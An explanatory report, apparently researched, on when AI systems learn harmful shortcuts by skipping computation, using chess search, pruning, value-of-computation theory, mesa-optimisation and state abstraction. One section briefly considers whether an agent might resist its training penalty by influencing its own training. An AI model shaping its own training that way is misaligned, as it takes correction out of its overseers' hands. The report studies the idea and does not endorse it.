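# Whether an AI Optimiser Learns to Discard Parts of Its Own Reasoning

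## What it means for an AI system to discard part of its reasoning

An artificial intelligence (AI) system discards part of its reasoning when it reaches an answer without some computation, information or written step that it could have used. Nearly every useful system does this, because complete reasoning usually takes too much computation. A chess program cannot examine every continuation of a game, and a language model that writes out its working uses computing time on every word. Developers therefore often reward systems for getting good results with little computation. A system rewarded this way may learn to skip work that never affected its answers, but it may also skip work that affected them only in cases too rare to show up in the score. Programmers of game-playing machines have dealt with this difference since 1950, and chess provides the clearest small examples.

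### Solving chess in fewer moves

"Solving chess in fewer moves" can mean winning in fewer moves on the board, such as mate in three instead of mate in ten, or choosing a move after examining fewer positions. Here it means the second, the amount of computation behind a decision. The two quantities vary independently, since a program can examine a billion positions to find a mate in three or win after examining almost none. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a machine from 1914 that forced checkmate with king and rook against a lone king, an ending simple enough for an explicit set of rules.

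In game theory, "solving" has a stricter meaning. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Solving the game means proving which of these holds. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) separates three levels of proof. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play from the starting position without giving a way to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise. The paper announced a weak solution of checkers, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced one of Othello. Both games were found to be draws.

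Nobody has done the same for chess. The Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, an article from the 2026 world title match, notes that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws. These results are fair evidence about the starting position, but a proof would need an answer to every move an opponent could make.

A heuristic, a rule that takes little compute and is usually but not always right, therefore cannot solve a game alone. It can, however, guide which positions a program tries to prove. Schaeffer and colleagues' checkers program used estimated scores to rank the positions still to be proved, and replaced the estimates with proven results wherever the final proof needed them. Takizawa started from predicted scores for Othello positions, and his program picked a set of positions that would settle the game if every prediction in the set was correct. A solver then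 checked the predictions. When one was wrong, the program replaced it with the true result and picked a new set.

These methods left out almost all of the possibilities. The forward search for checkers covered roughly 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions. The result can still be certain, as long as the positions examined prove that the rest cannot change it.

### Search trees, evaluation and minimax

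A chess program usually chooses a move by searching, which means generating possible continuations and comparing their outcomes. The positions it could examine form a search tree, in which a line joins each position to those reachable from it in one move. One move by one player is a ply, and the depth of a search is the number of plies it looks ahead. The tree grows quickly with depth. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a White move and a Black reply, and 10^120 for a game in which each side makes 40 moves. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

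The program therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions there, the leaves of the tree, with an evaluation function. Shannon's example function adds up material, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total and makes small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. He set the king at 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain.

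A function that evaluates game positions is usually a heuristic, but a few games have an exact one. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the function writes the pile sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, which puts two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A Nim machine needs to test only the positions one move ahead, and it can discard the whole tree below them without playing any worse.

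A chess program uses minimax to turn leaf scores into a move. Higher scores favour the player choosing the move, so the program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score. It assigns that minimum to the move, then plays the move with the highest minimum. In a deeper tree, it alternates between taking the minimum and the maximum at each ply, working back from the leaves to the current position.

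Suppose White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the leaf scores are correct. Black's replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5 after move A, and 2 and 7 after move B. Move C gives up the queen, but both replies allow a forced mate, scored at 100. The minima are 3, 2 and 100, so minimax plays C after reading six leaves.

Alpha-beta, the standard refinement of minimax, finds the same move by evaluating five replies. It keeps two running bounds. Alpha is the score White can already secure, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. After A, alpha is 3. The first reply to B is worth 2, and Black could choose it, so B is worth at most 2. White will prefer A whatever the other reply to B is worth, so the program skips that reply. The first reply to C is worth 100, but the second might still make C worse than A, so the program evaluates both.

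A rule that drops any move losing material is reasonable, since most moves that give away a queen are blunders. With this rule added, the program discards C before searching below it, evaluates three leaves, and plays A.

| Procedure | Leaf scores read | Leaves | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full minimax | A: 3, 5; B: 2, 7; C: 100, 100 | 6 | C |
| Alpha-beta | A: 3, 5; B: 2; C: 100, 100 | 5 | C |
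| Alpha-beta without moves that lose material | A: 3, 5; B: 2 | 3 | A |

### Sound and unsound pruning

Pruning means leaving part of a search tree unexamined. (Engineers also use the word for deleting weights from a neural network, which this report calls weight pruning.) Pruning is sound when the omitted parts provably cannot change the decision, as in alpha-beta. The material rule's pruning is unsound, but this can't be seen from the leaf count. If the sacrifice had failed, with one reply to C worth −6, all three procedures would have played A, and a developer who looked only at results and computation used would have preferred the program with the rule.

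The same rule does no damage if the program uses it to decide the order in which it examines moves. A program that examines C last, instead of dropping it, still evaluates five leaves and still plays C. Examining C first reduces the total to four leaves, because alpha reaches 100 before the program looks at A, and one reply is then enough to rule out each of A and B.

Four is the minimum for this tree. For a tree with b moves at every position and depth d, alpha-beta in the best case reads

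b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits the most elegant proof to the computer scientists Knuth and Moore. The formula has a simple reading. To show that White can get a certain score, a program needs one good White move at each White turn and every Black reply to it, which makes b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. To show that White can get no more, it needs every White move and one good reply to each, which makes b^⌈d/2⌉. The two sets have a single leaf in common, the line of best play, hence the subtraction.

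Marsland puts the average for chess at about 35 moves per position. At a depth of four plies, full minimax then evaluates 35^4 = 1,500,625 leaves, while alpha-beta in the best case evaluates 35^2 + 35^2 − 1 = 2,449, about 613 times fewer. With about twice as many evaluations as the full four-ply search, alpha-beta could reach eight plies (3,001,249 leaves). Real programs fall short of this because the minimum requires examining the best move first at every position, and finding the best move is the purpose of the search. They approximate this order with heuristics, such as first trying captures or a move that has just refuted a different line.

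Pruning further usually means losing the guarantee. Some programs of the 1960s considered only the N most promising moves at each position, with N shrinking as the depth grew. Marsland considered this method, called forward pruning, generally unreliable, though he acknowledged that sound versions exist and hoped for more. For example, a program that cuts off a branch by assuming the side to move can always improve its score goes wrong in zugzwang, a position in which every available move makes things worse.

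Shannon thought that searching every move to a fixed depth would be slow and weak, so he proposed a program that would screen moves and explore only some. He warned from the start that the screen should not discard moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. Move C is one of them. Early programmers mostly followed his selective plan, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, until faster computers and better algorithms let fuller searches overtake it in the 1970s. Modern engines are closer to full search but still select, for instance with null-move pruning, which tests a position by letting one side pass.

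Alpha-beta's soundness also guarantees only the result that full minimax would return at the same depth with the same evaluation function. The depth limit already discards all positions beyond it. If the evaluation function in the example had counted only material, full minimax would have scored C as the loss of a queen and rejected it too.

Marsland illustrates the problem, which chess programmers call the horizon effect, with a White bishop attacking the Black queen along a diagonal. Black blocks with a pawn, the bishop takes it, and Black blocks with another. After four pawns, an eight-ply search ends with the queen still on the board, and the program scores the line as if the pawns had saved the queen. The usual remedy is to extend the search through captures and other forcing moves until the position is calm.

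### Branches, information and written steps

An AI system can discard branches of a search, information from its representation of the problem, or steps from its written reasoning.

A representation is the set of numbers a system uses to encode its input at some stage of processing. Shannon encoded a chess position as 64 numbers, one for each square, plus one for the side to move. His definition of a position also included whether the kings and rooks have moved, which determines the right to castle, and the last move, which determines whether a pawn can capture *en passant*. He left these out of the encoding for simplicity. Two positions that differ only in castling rights therefore have identical numbers, and a program searching over those numbers cannot tell them apart. This often makes no difference, but when castling is the defender's only escape, the program may calculate with the wrong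 list of legal moves.

A less obvious case arose in the checkers project. Players can reach the same position by different routes, and some draws depend on the route because they result from repetition. A program that stores a result by position alone, without the moves that led there, can therefore record a draw wrongly. Schaeffer and colleagues had to develop an improved algorithm to handle this problem.

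In those programs a person decided what to encode, whereas a neural network learns its representations during training and nobody lists what they contain. Information is erased if it can't be recovered from the representation. It is unused if it is present but doesn't help determine the output, though a later stage of processing could still use it.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. A language model is a neural network that generates text in small units called tokens. It computes each token from the text so far, so it can use a written result in later steps. For 17 × 24, a model might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then the sum, 408, then a check by another method. If the first working was right, dropping the check saves tokens and does not change the answer. If the model leaves out the 68, it has to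 compute that number internally or guess. Because a model may carry out a step without writing it, a shorter text is not enough by itself to establish how much computation has been dropped.

A shortcut is any learned way of reaching an answer with less computation or less information. It is harmful if the damage from its errors outweighs the benefit of the computation it saves in the conditions where the system is used.

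### The training process and the trained system

A programmer wrote the material rule in the chess example. Trained systems acquire such rules without anyone writing them.

A neural network is in effect a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind of training, a program runs the network on worked examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Reinforcement learning uses a score, called a reward, instead of worked examples. The network plays a game or answers a question and receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make actions that earned more reward more likely.

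The reward can include penalties, such as a length penalty that makes longer written reasoning worth less. A correct answer might earn 1 point minus 0.001 per token, so a 200-token solution earns 0.8 and a 50-token solution earns 0.95. All of these adjustments reflect the training distribution, which is the range of cases the system trains on and how often each occurs. If winning queen sacrifices never occur in training, there is no opportunity to correct a rule that rejects them.

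Two optimisers can be at work in such a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The training process is an optimiser because it searches over possible weights. The trained network may also be one if it runs through possible moves during play and compares their outcomes, but not if it applies a collection of heuristics instead. The paper calls the training process the base optimiser, and calls a trained network that itself searches a mesa-optimiser.

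Both the training process and the trained system can leave reasoning out. Training does so lastingly when it produces weights that never carry out some computation. A trained system that searches can skip a branch in one position and examine a similar branch in the next, depending on what it computes in each. "The AI learned to ignore queen sacrifices" could describe a network that cannot examine them or one that can but rarely does. Neither case requires anything like a wish to save effort. The two cases are also hard to tell apart from outside because, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour.

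They offer a toy model of how the work divides between the two. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies P bits in total and has to serve N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of the supply. What remains goes into ready-made heuristics, and each situation gets an equal share of it. Search at run time goes entirely to the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

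(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training favours the x that makes this largest. Take the simplest case, where f(x) = cx. The sum becomes P/N + x(1 − c/N), so search at run time pays when N is greater than c, and ready-made heuristics do better when N is smaller. Varied environments favour search, in other words. Hubinger and colleagues point to chess and Go, where the best programs of the time kept an explicit tree search and used learned heuristics to guide it.

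The model does not penalise run-time search. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a penalty on computing time would push the training process towards working out heuristics in advance, leaving less searching to the trained network. They present this as a hypothesis based on theory rather than experiment. The heuristics that replace search may be as exact as the rule for Nim or as fallible as the rule against losing material, and the time penalty by itself favours both equally.

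## Theory: when skipping a computation pays

A computation is worth doing if its expected improvement to the decision exceeds the value of the time it takes. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used this principle to decide which parts of a game tree a program should search. The principle can also be used to test shortcuts that a system learns in training. A shortcut that suits the training cases and the training penalty on computation can lose more than it saves if either changes.

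### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of a search as a decision in its own right, like a move on the board. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from their later book, sets out the basic formula. If a program favours move α now and would favour move α_S after a computation S, the value of S is

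V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

Here U is utility, a measure of how good a move's result is, and TC(|S|) is the utility lost to the time S takes. The program cannot determine in advance which move it will rank highest after S, so it has to average over the possible results.

In the earlier example, White's move A is worth 3, B is worth at most 2 and C gives up the queen. If the program has not yet looked below C, it might estimate from similar positions a 1% chance of a forced mate, worth 100, and a 99% chance that the sacrifice fails, worth −6. Examining C fully would change the move only if the mate is there, for a gain of 100 − 3 = 97. The expected benefit is therefore 0.01 × 97 = 0.97, so the examination is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth 0.5, but not if it is worth 1.5.

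Examining B more closely has no benefit. Russell calls such a position irrelevant in a 1990 sequel, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, because no change in its value can alter which move currently looks best. Alpha-beta skips only irrelevant positions. A program guided by the value of computation also skips positions whose expected benefit is positive but too small to justify the computing time, so it will sometimes miss a win even though its decision to skip was reasonable.

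### Simplifying assumptions and the Othello results

The ideal procedure is to keep performing the computation with the highest expected value until none has a positive value, then play the move that looks best. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway and colleagues, 2017), which applies machine learning to this problem, fully defines this value as the expected improvement from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation done along the way. Calculating it exactly requires planning all future computation, which can be harder than choosing the move.

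Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the problem by assuming that the value lost to delay depends only on how long a computation lasts, whatever move the program eventually plays. Their program also compares single steps of computation, without planning sequences of them. It values each step as if the program had to move immediately afterwards, which they call the single-step assumption.

The queen sacrifice shows how this last assumption can fail. Suppose each of Black's two replies to C has an estimated value of −6, and the program examines one reply per step. If either reply turns out to allow mate, Black still has the other, so C stays at −6 and White still plays A. Neither step alone can change White's move, so the program assigns each a benefit of zero and stops, even though examining both replies could reveal a forced win.

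Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the assumption does not hold in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that the one-step rule "has a tendency to stop too early", since changing a decision often takes several computations. They also prove that the optimal rule continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the one-step rule never continues when it should stop.

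Even so, the approach worked well in Othello. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same evaluation function. Russell's sequel refined the method so that the new version, MGSS2, could stop partway through a position's replies. He chose how heavily the program weighed time so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, so the number of positions examined is more informative than the score.

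| Alpha-beta depth | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 plies | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At six plies, alpha-beta examined about 60 times as many positions. Russell called the results preliminary, and eight games is a small sample. The counts also leave out the work of estimating which positions are worth examining. The program avoided part of that work by using tables prepared in advance.

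Selective search of this kind needs good estimates of what each computation might reveal, and those estimates depend on the other options available. Hay and colleagues give an example with two uncertain options, where finding out the true value of either subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case. If any third option is very poor, examining the first option first gives an average payoff of 1.05, against 1.01 for starting with the second. If there is also a safe option worth 1, the averages are 1.14 and 1.20, so it is better to start with the second. A fixed ranking of what to examine can therefore be right in one position and wrong in another, even when the ranked options are identical.

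### Bounded optimality

Calculating the value of every computation also takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this regress by comparing whole programs. They contrast their standard with three older ones. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, which no real machine can do in a complicated environment because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started, but in chess it might take 10^50 times too long. A metalevel-rational agent chooses the best combination of computations and action at each decision, but this standard doesn't count the time needed to find that combination.

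A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. In symbols, for a machine M and the set L_M of programs it can run, the best program is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of Σ_E p(E) V(l, M, E)

where p(E) is the probability of meeting environment E and V is the program's score there, with any penalty for slowness included. The definition does not require the program to be right in any particular position. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. The best program for it might well mishandle a kind of queen sacrifice that those grandmasters hardly ever play. Against opponents who play it often, a different program could be best.

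They prove that, for a series of separate decisions in which each unit of time spent subtracts a fixed amount c from a decision's value, the best program uses the procedure with the highest q_i − c·t_i. Here q_i is the average quality of procedure i's decisions, and t_i is the time it takes to make one.

Their example is a machine that reads postcodes on letters, with an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t) after t seconds. A correct reading scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each second subtracts 0.01. The best reading time is then 5.0 seconds, with 1.1% of letters misread. If each second subtracts 0.1 instead, the best time falls to 2.4 seconds and the misreadings rise to 11.1%. Each reading time is optimal for its penalty, so the shorter one is a mistake only if 0.1 overstates the value of a second.

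A system can save time and still use a longer method when there is time for it. In a simulation of the mail sorter, letters arrived at random intervals, so the time available for each was unpredictable. A sequence of networks, running from quickest to slowest, did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive rate, six letters a minute. If the next letter came early, the machine already had an answer from a quicker network, and otherwise a slower one could improve on it.

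Russell and Subramanian also prove that, with high probability, a program built from learned procedures falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q, where ε bounds the shortfall of each learned procedure and ε_q bounds the error in estimating its quality. More training examples reduce both. The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same environments the program will work in, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold if those environments change.

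### A test for a harmful shortcut

The rule for a fixed time cost leads to a simple test. Suppose a system can make a decision with or without some extra computation of k units, such as tokens or positions examined, and the training reward subtracts λ for each unit. In training, the computation changes the decision with probability p, and each change improves the result by G on average. The computation brings in pG and costs λk, so training favours skipping it when

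pG < λk

In use, the computation changes the decision with probability q. If the price per unit is still λ, skipping loses value when qG is greater than λk. The shortcut is then both attractive in training and harmful in use whenever

pG < λk < qG

Let p = 0.001, G = 1 and λk = 0.005. The computation adds 0.001 per decision on average and subtracts 0.005, so skipping it gains 0.004. If it changes 5% of decisions in use and λk is unchanged, it adds 0.05, and skipping it loses 0.045 per decision. Skipping breaks even when the computation changes 0.5% of decisions. If the 5% rate applies to only some decisions and the original 0.1% rate applies to the rest, skipping starts to lose once the first group makes up about 8% of the total.

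Because p and G enter only as a product, higher stakes have the same effect as higher frequency. If the computation still changes one decision in a thousand, but each change is now worth 50, the loss from skipping it is again 0.045 per decision. G is a net figure, so a computation that sometimes turns a good decision into a bad one has a lower G. If it does so often enough, the system is better off without it even if running it uses no resources.

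Sound pruning always passes the test because it skips only computations that cannot change the decision, so p = q = 0 wherever the system is used. The Nim rule is another example. A low p alone is weaker evidence because it describes only the training cases.

The system could also learn to recognise the decisions where the computation matters, rather than performing it always or never. With a perfect detector that incurs a penalty of d per decision, the system performs the full computation only when needed and gains p(G − λk) − d per decision over always skipping. With the figures above, this gain is 0.000995 − d, so a detector with a penalty of 0.002, less than half that of the computation, would still do worse in training than always skipping. Where the computation matters in 5% of decisions, the same detector would gain 0.04775 per decision.

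### Four causes of harmful skipping

The most familiar cause is that rare cases become common, as when users ask different questions from those in the training set or a program meets different opponents. The shortcut can also cause this change. If a chess program stops examining queen sacrifices, an opponent who notices will play more of them. q then rises because the program has learned to expect a low p.

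Training can also penalise computation too heavily, even if the cases are the same as in use. Suppose the computation changes 0.3% of decisions both in training and in use, with G = 1. Training applies a penalty of 0.005 each time it runs, but the resources it uses are worth only 0.001. Skipping it then raises the reward by 0.002 per decision but makes the real outcome worse by 0.002. A length penalty on written reasoning works this way, and its size need not match what the extra tokens cost or how much a wrong answer harms the user.

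A system may also fail to perform a worthwhile computation because the longer method is harder to learn. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as a question of reachability. Training changes a network in small steps, so it can usually reach a complicated method only if the intermediate networks improve most of the way. But a search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

A network that has learned to check only one of the two replies to the queen sacrifice still cannot tell whether C is safe to play, and may score no better than a network that checks neither. Training then has little to reinforce, even if the benefit of checking both replies would easily justify the computation. This can happen without any penalty on computation, and removing a penalty will not necessarily fix it.

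The remaining cause is that deciding when to think also takes computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that time used for this decision cannot be used to solve the problem, so a system has to divide its resources between the two. If recognising the hard cases takes a lot of computation, a system may do better in training by treating every case alike, as in the example where the detector carried a penalty of 0.002.

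Steven Minton found a practical form of this difficulty, the utility problem, while working on Prodigy, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. His *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988) measures the utility of a rule as the average time it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, minus the average time spent checking whether it applies. Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds in 2% of positions, an average of 1 millisecond per position. If checking the rule takes 1.5 milliseconds in every position, the rule slows the program down. A program that keeps everything it learns can therefore slow down as its knowledge grows. Prodigy estimated the utility of its rules and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved.

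Minton's remedy is sensible for the problems on which the program measures its rules. But a rule for spotting rare but important cases will look useless during a period when none occur, and the program may throw it away. A system can do some of the computation for checking before it has to make a decision. Horvitz and colleagues (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, propose analysing past problem-solving offline, weighted by the problems the system expects to meet. A detector then needs less computation to run, but it again depends on what the system expects.

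### Whether training favours search or heuristics

These causes matter most for a system that relies on ready-made heuristics. A system that searches at run time can still find a good sacrifice that was rare in training. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model gives one reason to expect trained networks to search when their environment is varied.

They also argue from compression. Training tends to produce simple networks, and a search procedure can be shorter than the list of instructions it replaces. For example, a general method for finding paths takes far fewer bits to describe than every turn of a long maze. A training process with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

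Favouring short descriptions encourages internal search, while favouring short running times discourages it. Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem, or the one with the fewest successive stages, never searches internally.

Vendrov (2022) disputes the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, selects for short descriptions strongly enough to favour search, because description length does not account for running time. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list repeatedly until it happens to be in order, which is too slow to be practical.

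A network's designers, by contrast, fix most of its computing budget before training begins. Vendrov's example allows 50 successive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Comparing many candidate actions would use up resources that could instead run a better direct policy. In the test above, this lost capacity counts against search even when the reward doesn't penalise computation.

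Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so search may be the best use of the budget. Future training methods might also impose a stronger preference for short descriptions, as evolution does by passing on a brain's design through a limited number of genes.

Much of the discussion that followed was about the meaning of "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. One critic replied that the relevant ability is a broader one, a general method that accepts many kinds of problem and returns a solution. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and compare few complete solutions. The critic counted this as search, but Vendrov considered it not very search-like. Another commenter expected a mixture, in which a network learns many heuristics and uses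 them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum.

Some objections do not depend on the definition. The researcher John Wentworth, whose earlier argument Vendrov had quoted, answered that some heuristics are useful across a wide range of problems, and that search is recursive. A procedure that solves a problem can also solve its subproblems, so a model that learns it once may use it many times. Another critic argued that a bundle of heuristics could not invent a steam engine without a long process of trial and error. Vendrov credited much of human success to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. The critic accepted that culture matters but did not think this made search any less useful.

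Vendrov's argument is strongest for a network that must answer in a single pass with a fixed amount of computation. It is weaker for a system that can store intermediate results and continue, since Hubinger and colleagues expect such storage to make search more likely. A language model can store intermediate results in its written reasoning, although doing so lowers its reward if the reward penalises length. Neither side offered experiments, and they disagreed even about existing systems. One commenter was sure that the policy network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, performs search internally. Vendrov expected that it does not, but was less certain because the network had been trained to imitate the results of a search.

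### Would a competent agent protect its own reasoning?

A system that understood its own situation might be expected to resist losing useful computation. If examining queen sacrifices improves its play, a competent chess agent has a reason to go on examining them. The statistician I. J. Good gave a precise version of this idea in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). His theorem says that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent, one that updates its probabilities correctly and then chooses the best action available. For actions with utilities U_i and a piece of evidence e,

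max_i E[U_i] ≤ E[max_i E[U_i | e]]

The left side is the expected utility of choosing now, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing after seeing e. The proof is that an agent that has seen e can still take the action it would have chosen without it, and switches only when e makes another action look better, so on average it is no worse off.

With the earlier figures, playing A at once gives White an expected utility of 3. If White can examine C without losing any utility, it finds the mate with probability 0.01 and otherwise plays A, for an expected utility of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. This is 0.97 more than playing A at once, the same gain found before.

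The theorem does not cover computation that has a cost, which Good treated separately. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of a second type of rationality, which takes "deliberation costs" into account. According to Hay and colleagues, an optimal agent facing such costs performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. If knowing the true value of C is worth 0.97 and each step costs 0.05, the average cannot exceed 19.4 steps, although a particular decision may take more.

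If a reward penalises computation too heavily, an agent that maximises it will skip more computation than its users would want, and a more competent agent will only follow the reward more closely. Understanding the reward does not give the agent a reason to reject the penalty. For that, it would need another goal, such as playing well regardless of how much computation it uses, and a way to influence its own training.

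Good's theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose examining C lowers the agent's score by 0.5. Examining it is then worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance of a mate is above 0.5/97, or about 0.52%. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.4% will not examine C. If the true chance in use is 5%, it loses an average of 0.05 × 97 − 0.5 = 4.35 per decision. But because it plays A and gets 3 each time, it receives no evidence that its estimate was too low.

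Learning from experience does not automatically remove this circularity. Russell suggested that a program could learn the value of different computations by measuring how much they improve its decisions, but it can measure only the computations it performs. A game engine may likewise not examine a move because its policy network gives that move a very low prior probability.

Some standard ways of choosing what to examine make the problem worse. Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by simulating continuations of the game, often chooses which moves to simulate using rules designed for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler learns how slot machines pay out by spending money on them, so the gambler has good reason to avoid machines that look bad. Simulating a bad move takes only computing time, and usually no more than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues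 conclude that programs using bandit rules to guide simulations explore low-rated actions too little.

An agent can examine some branches that seem not worth examining. If it examines C in one position out of every hundred, chosen at random, the penalty for the extra computation averages 0.005 per decision. After 1,000 decisions it has examined C ten times. If C really contains a mate in 5% of positions, the chance that the agent has found at least one is 40%, rising to over 99% after 10,000 decisions. The calculation for a single move leaves out this benefit, because the examination mainly improves later decisions. An agent that recognises its estimate might be wrong and expects many similar positions can therefore have a reason to keep checking. That reason weakens as the penalty for each check rises or the agent becomes more confident in its estimate, and it disappears if the agent assigns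 zero probability to the omitted branch being useful.

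## Information left out of a representation: theory and experiments

If an agent's representation gives two positions the same code, the agent averages the results from both, and checking more branches cannot correct its estimates. The theory of state abstraction gives conditions under which positions can share a code without any loss.

### When two positions can share a code

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of a problem to an abstract state, which several states may share. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought earlier proposals into one framework. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Each type of abstraction in the framework corresponds to a condition that two states must meet before φ may merge them (*A Theory of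 Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

A strict condition for merging two states into one abstract state is that every action has the same expected reward in both, and the same probability of leading to each abstract state. A program that simulates play using only abstract states will then correctly predict future reward for any policy that chooses actions by abstract state.

A weaker condition asks only for the same action values. The value Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. The function may merge s₁ and s₂ if

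Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

An abstraction can treat two states as one even if they lead to quite different continuations, as long as the continuations are worth the same. This preserves enough information to learn optimal play. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates a theorem that Q-learning with such an abstraction still converges to the optimal values of the original problem. Q-learning estimates action values from experience, and the theorem assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

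The weakest condition for merging two states is that they have the same best action. Suppose White's best move in each of two chess positions is to capture a rook, which wins the game in one and only delays defeat in the other. A program that merges the positions still plays the right move in both. But if it has to choose between them one move earlier, it cannot tell which one wins.

The same reasoning applies to neural networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats a network's internal features as the abstract state and its remaining layers as a function that estimates value from them.

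Castling rights are a case that fails all of these conditions. White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, Black has a king on d8 and a rook on b2, and it is White's move. If White can still castle, castling wins, because the white rook lands on d1 with check, the king lands on c1 next to the black rook, and White captures that rook on the next move. If White's king or rook has already moved, castling is illegal and the position is a draw, which White can hold by playing the rook to d1.

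A program using Shannon's encoding, which omits castling rights, has to make the same choice in both positions. If White has lost the right to castle in 99% of cases, the best fixed choice is the rook move, which is wrong 1% of the time. If the two cases are equally common, any fixed choice is wrong 50% of the time, counting an attempt to castle illegally as an error. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, always playing the rook move loses an average of 0.005 per position in the first mixture and 0.25 in the second. By the earlier test, omitting castling rights is a harmful shortcut if the system is trained on the first mixture and used on the second, and recording them would lower its score by between 0.005 and 0.25 per position.

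Most useful abstractions involve some risk of this kind. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate abstractions because exact ones are little help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike.

### Compression and later processing

The information bottleneck is a general formula for the trade-off between a compact representation and a useful one. Let X be the input, T its representation and Y the quantity to predict, such as the best move. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. The method chooses T to minimise

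I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β is the number of bits of storage that one bit of relevant information is worth.

Suppose White is equally likely to have kept or lost the right to castle, whatever the rest of the board looks like, and that this right determines the best move in 1% of positions. Recording it everywhere adds 1 bit to I(X;T) but only 0.01 bits on average to I(T;Y), so it is worthwhile only if β is above 100. Recording it only in the positions where it matters adds 0.01 bits to each term, so β needs only to exceed 1, but the encoder then needs a detector for those positions, which has its own penalty. The formula also measures only bits, so a distinction that decides the game has no more weight than one that decides a pawn.

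Once an encoder has merged two cases, later processing cannot separate them again. The data processing inequality expresses this for any Z computed from T alone:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X)

In the rook ending with equal frequencies, the full position contains 1 bit of information about the best move and the merged code contains none. A larger network or a deeper search working from the merged code will still be wrong half the time. This limit does not apply if a later stage has access to the original position or the record of the game.

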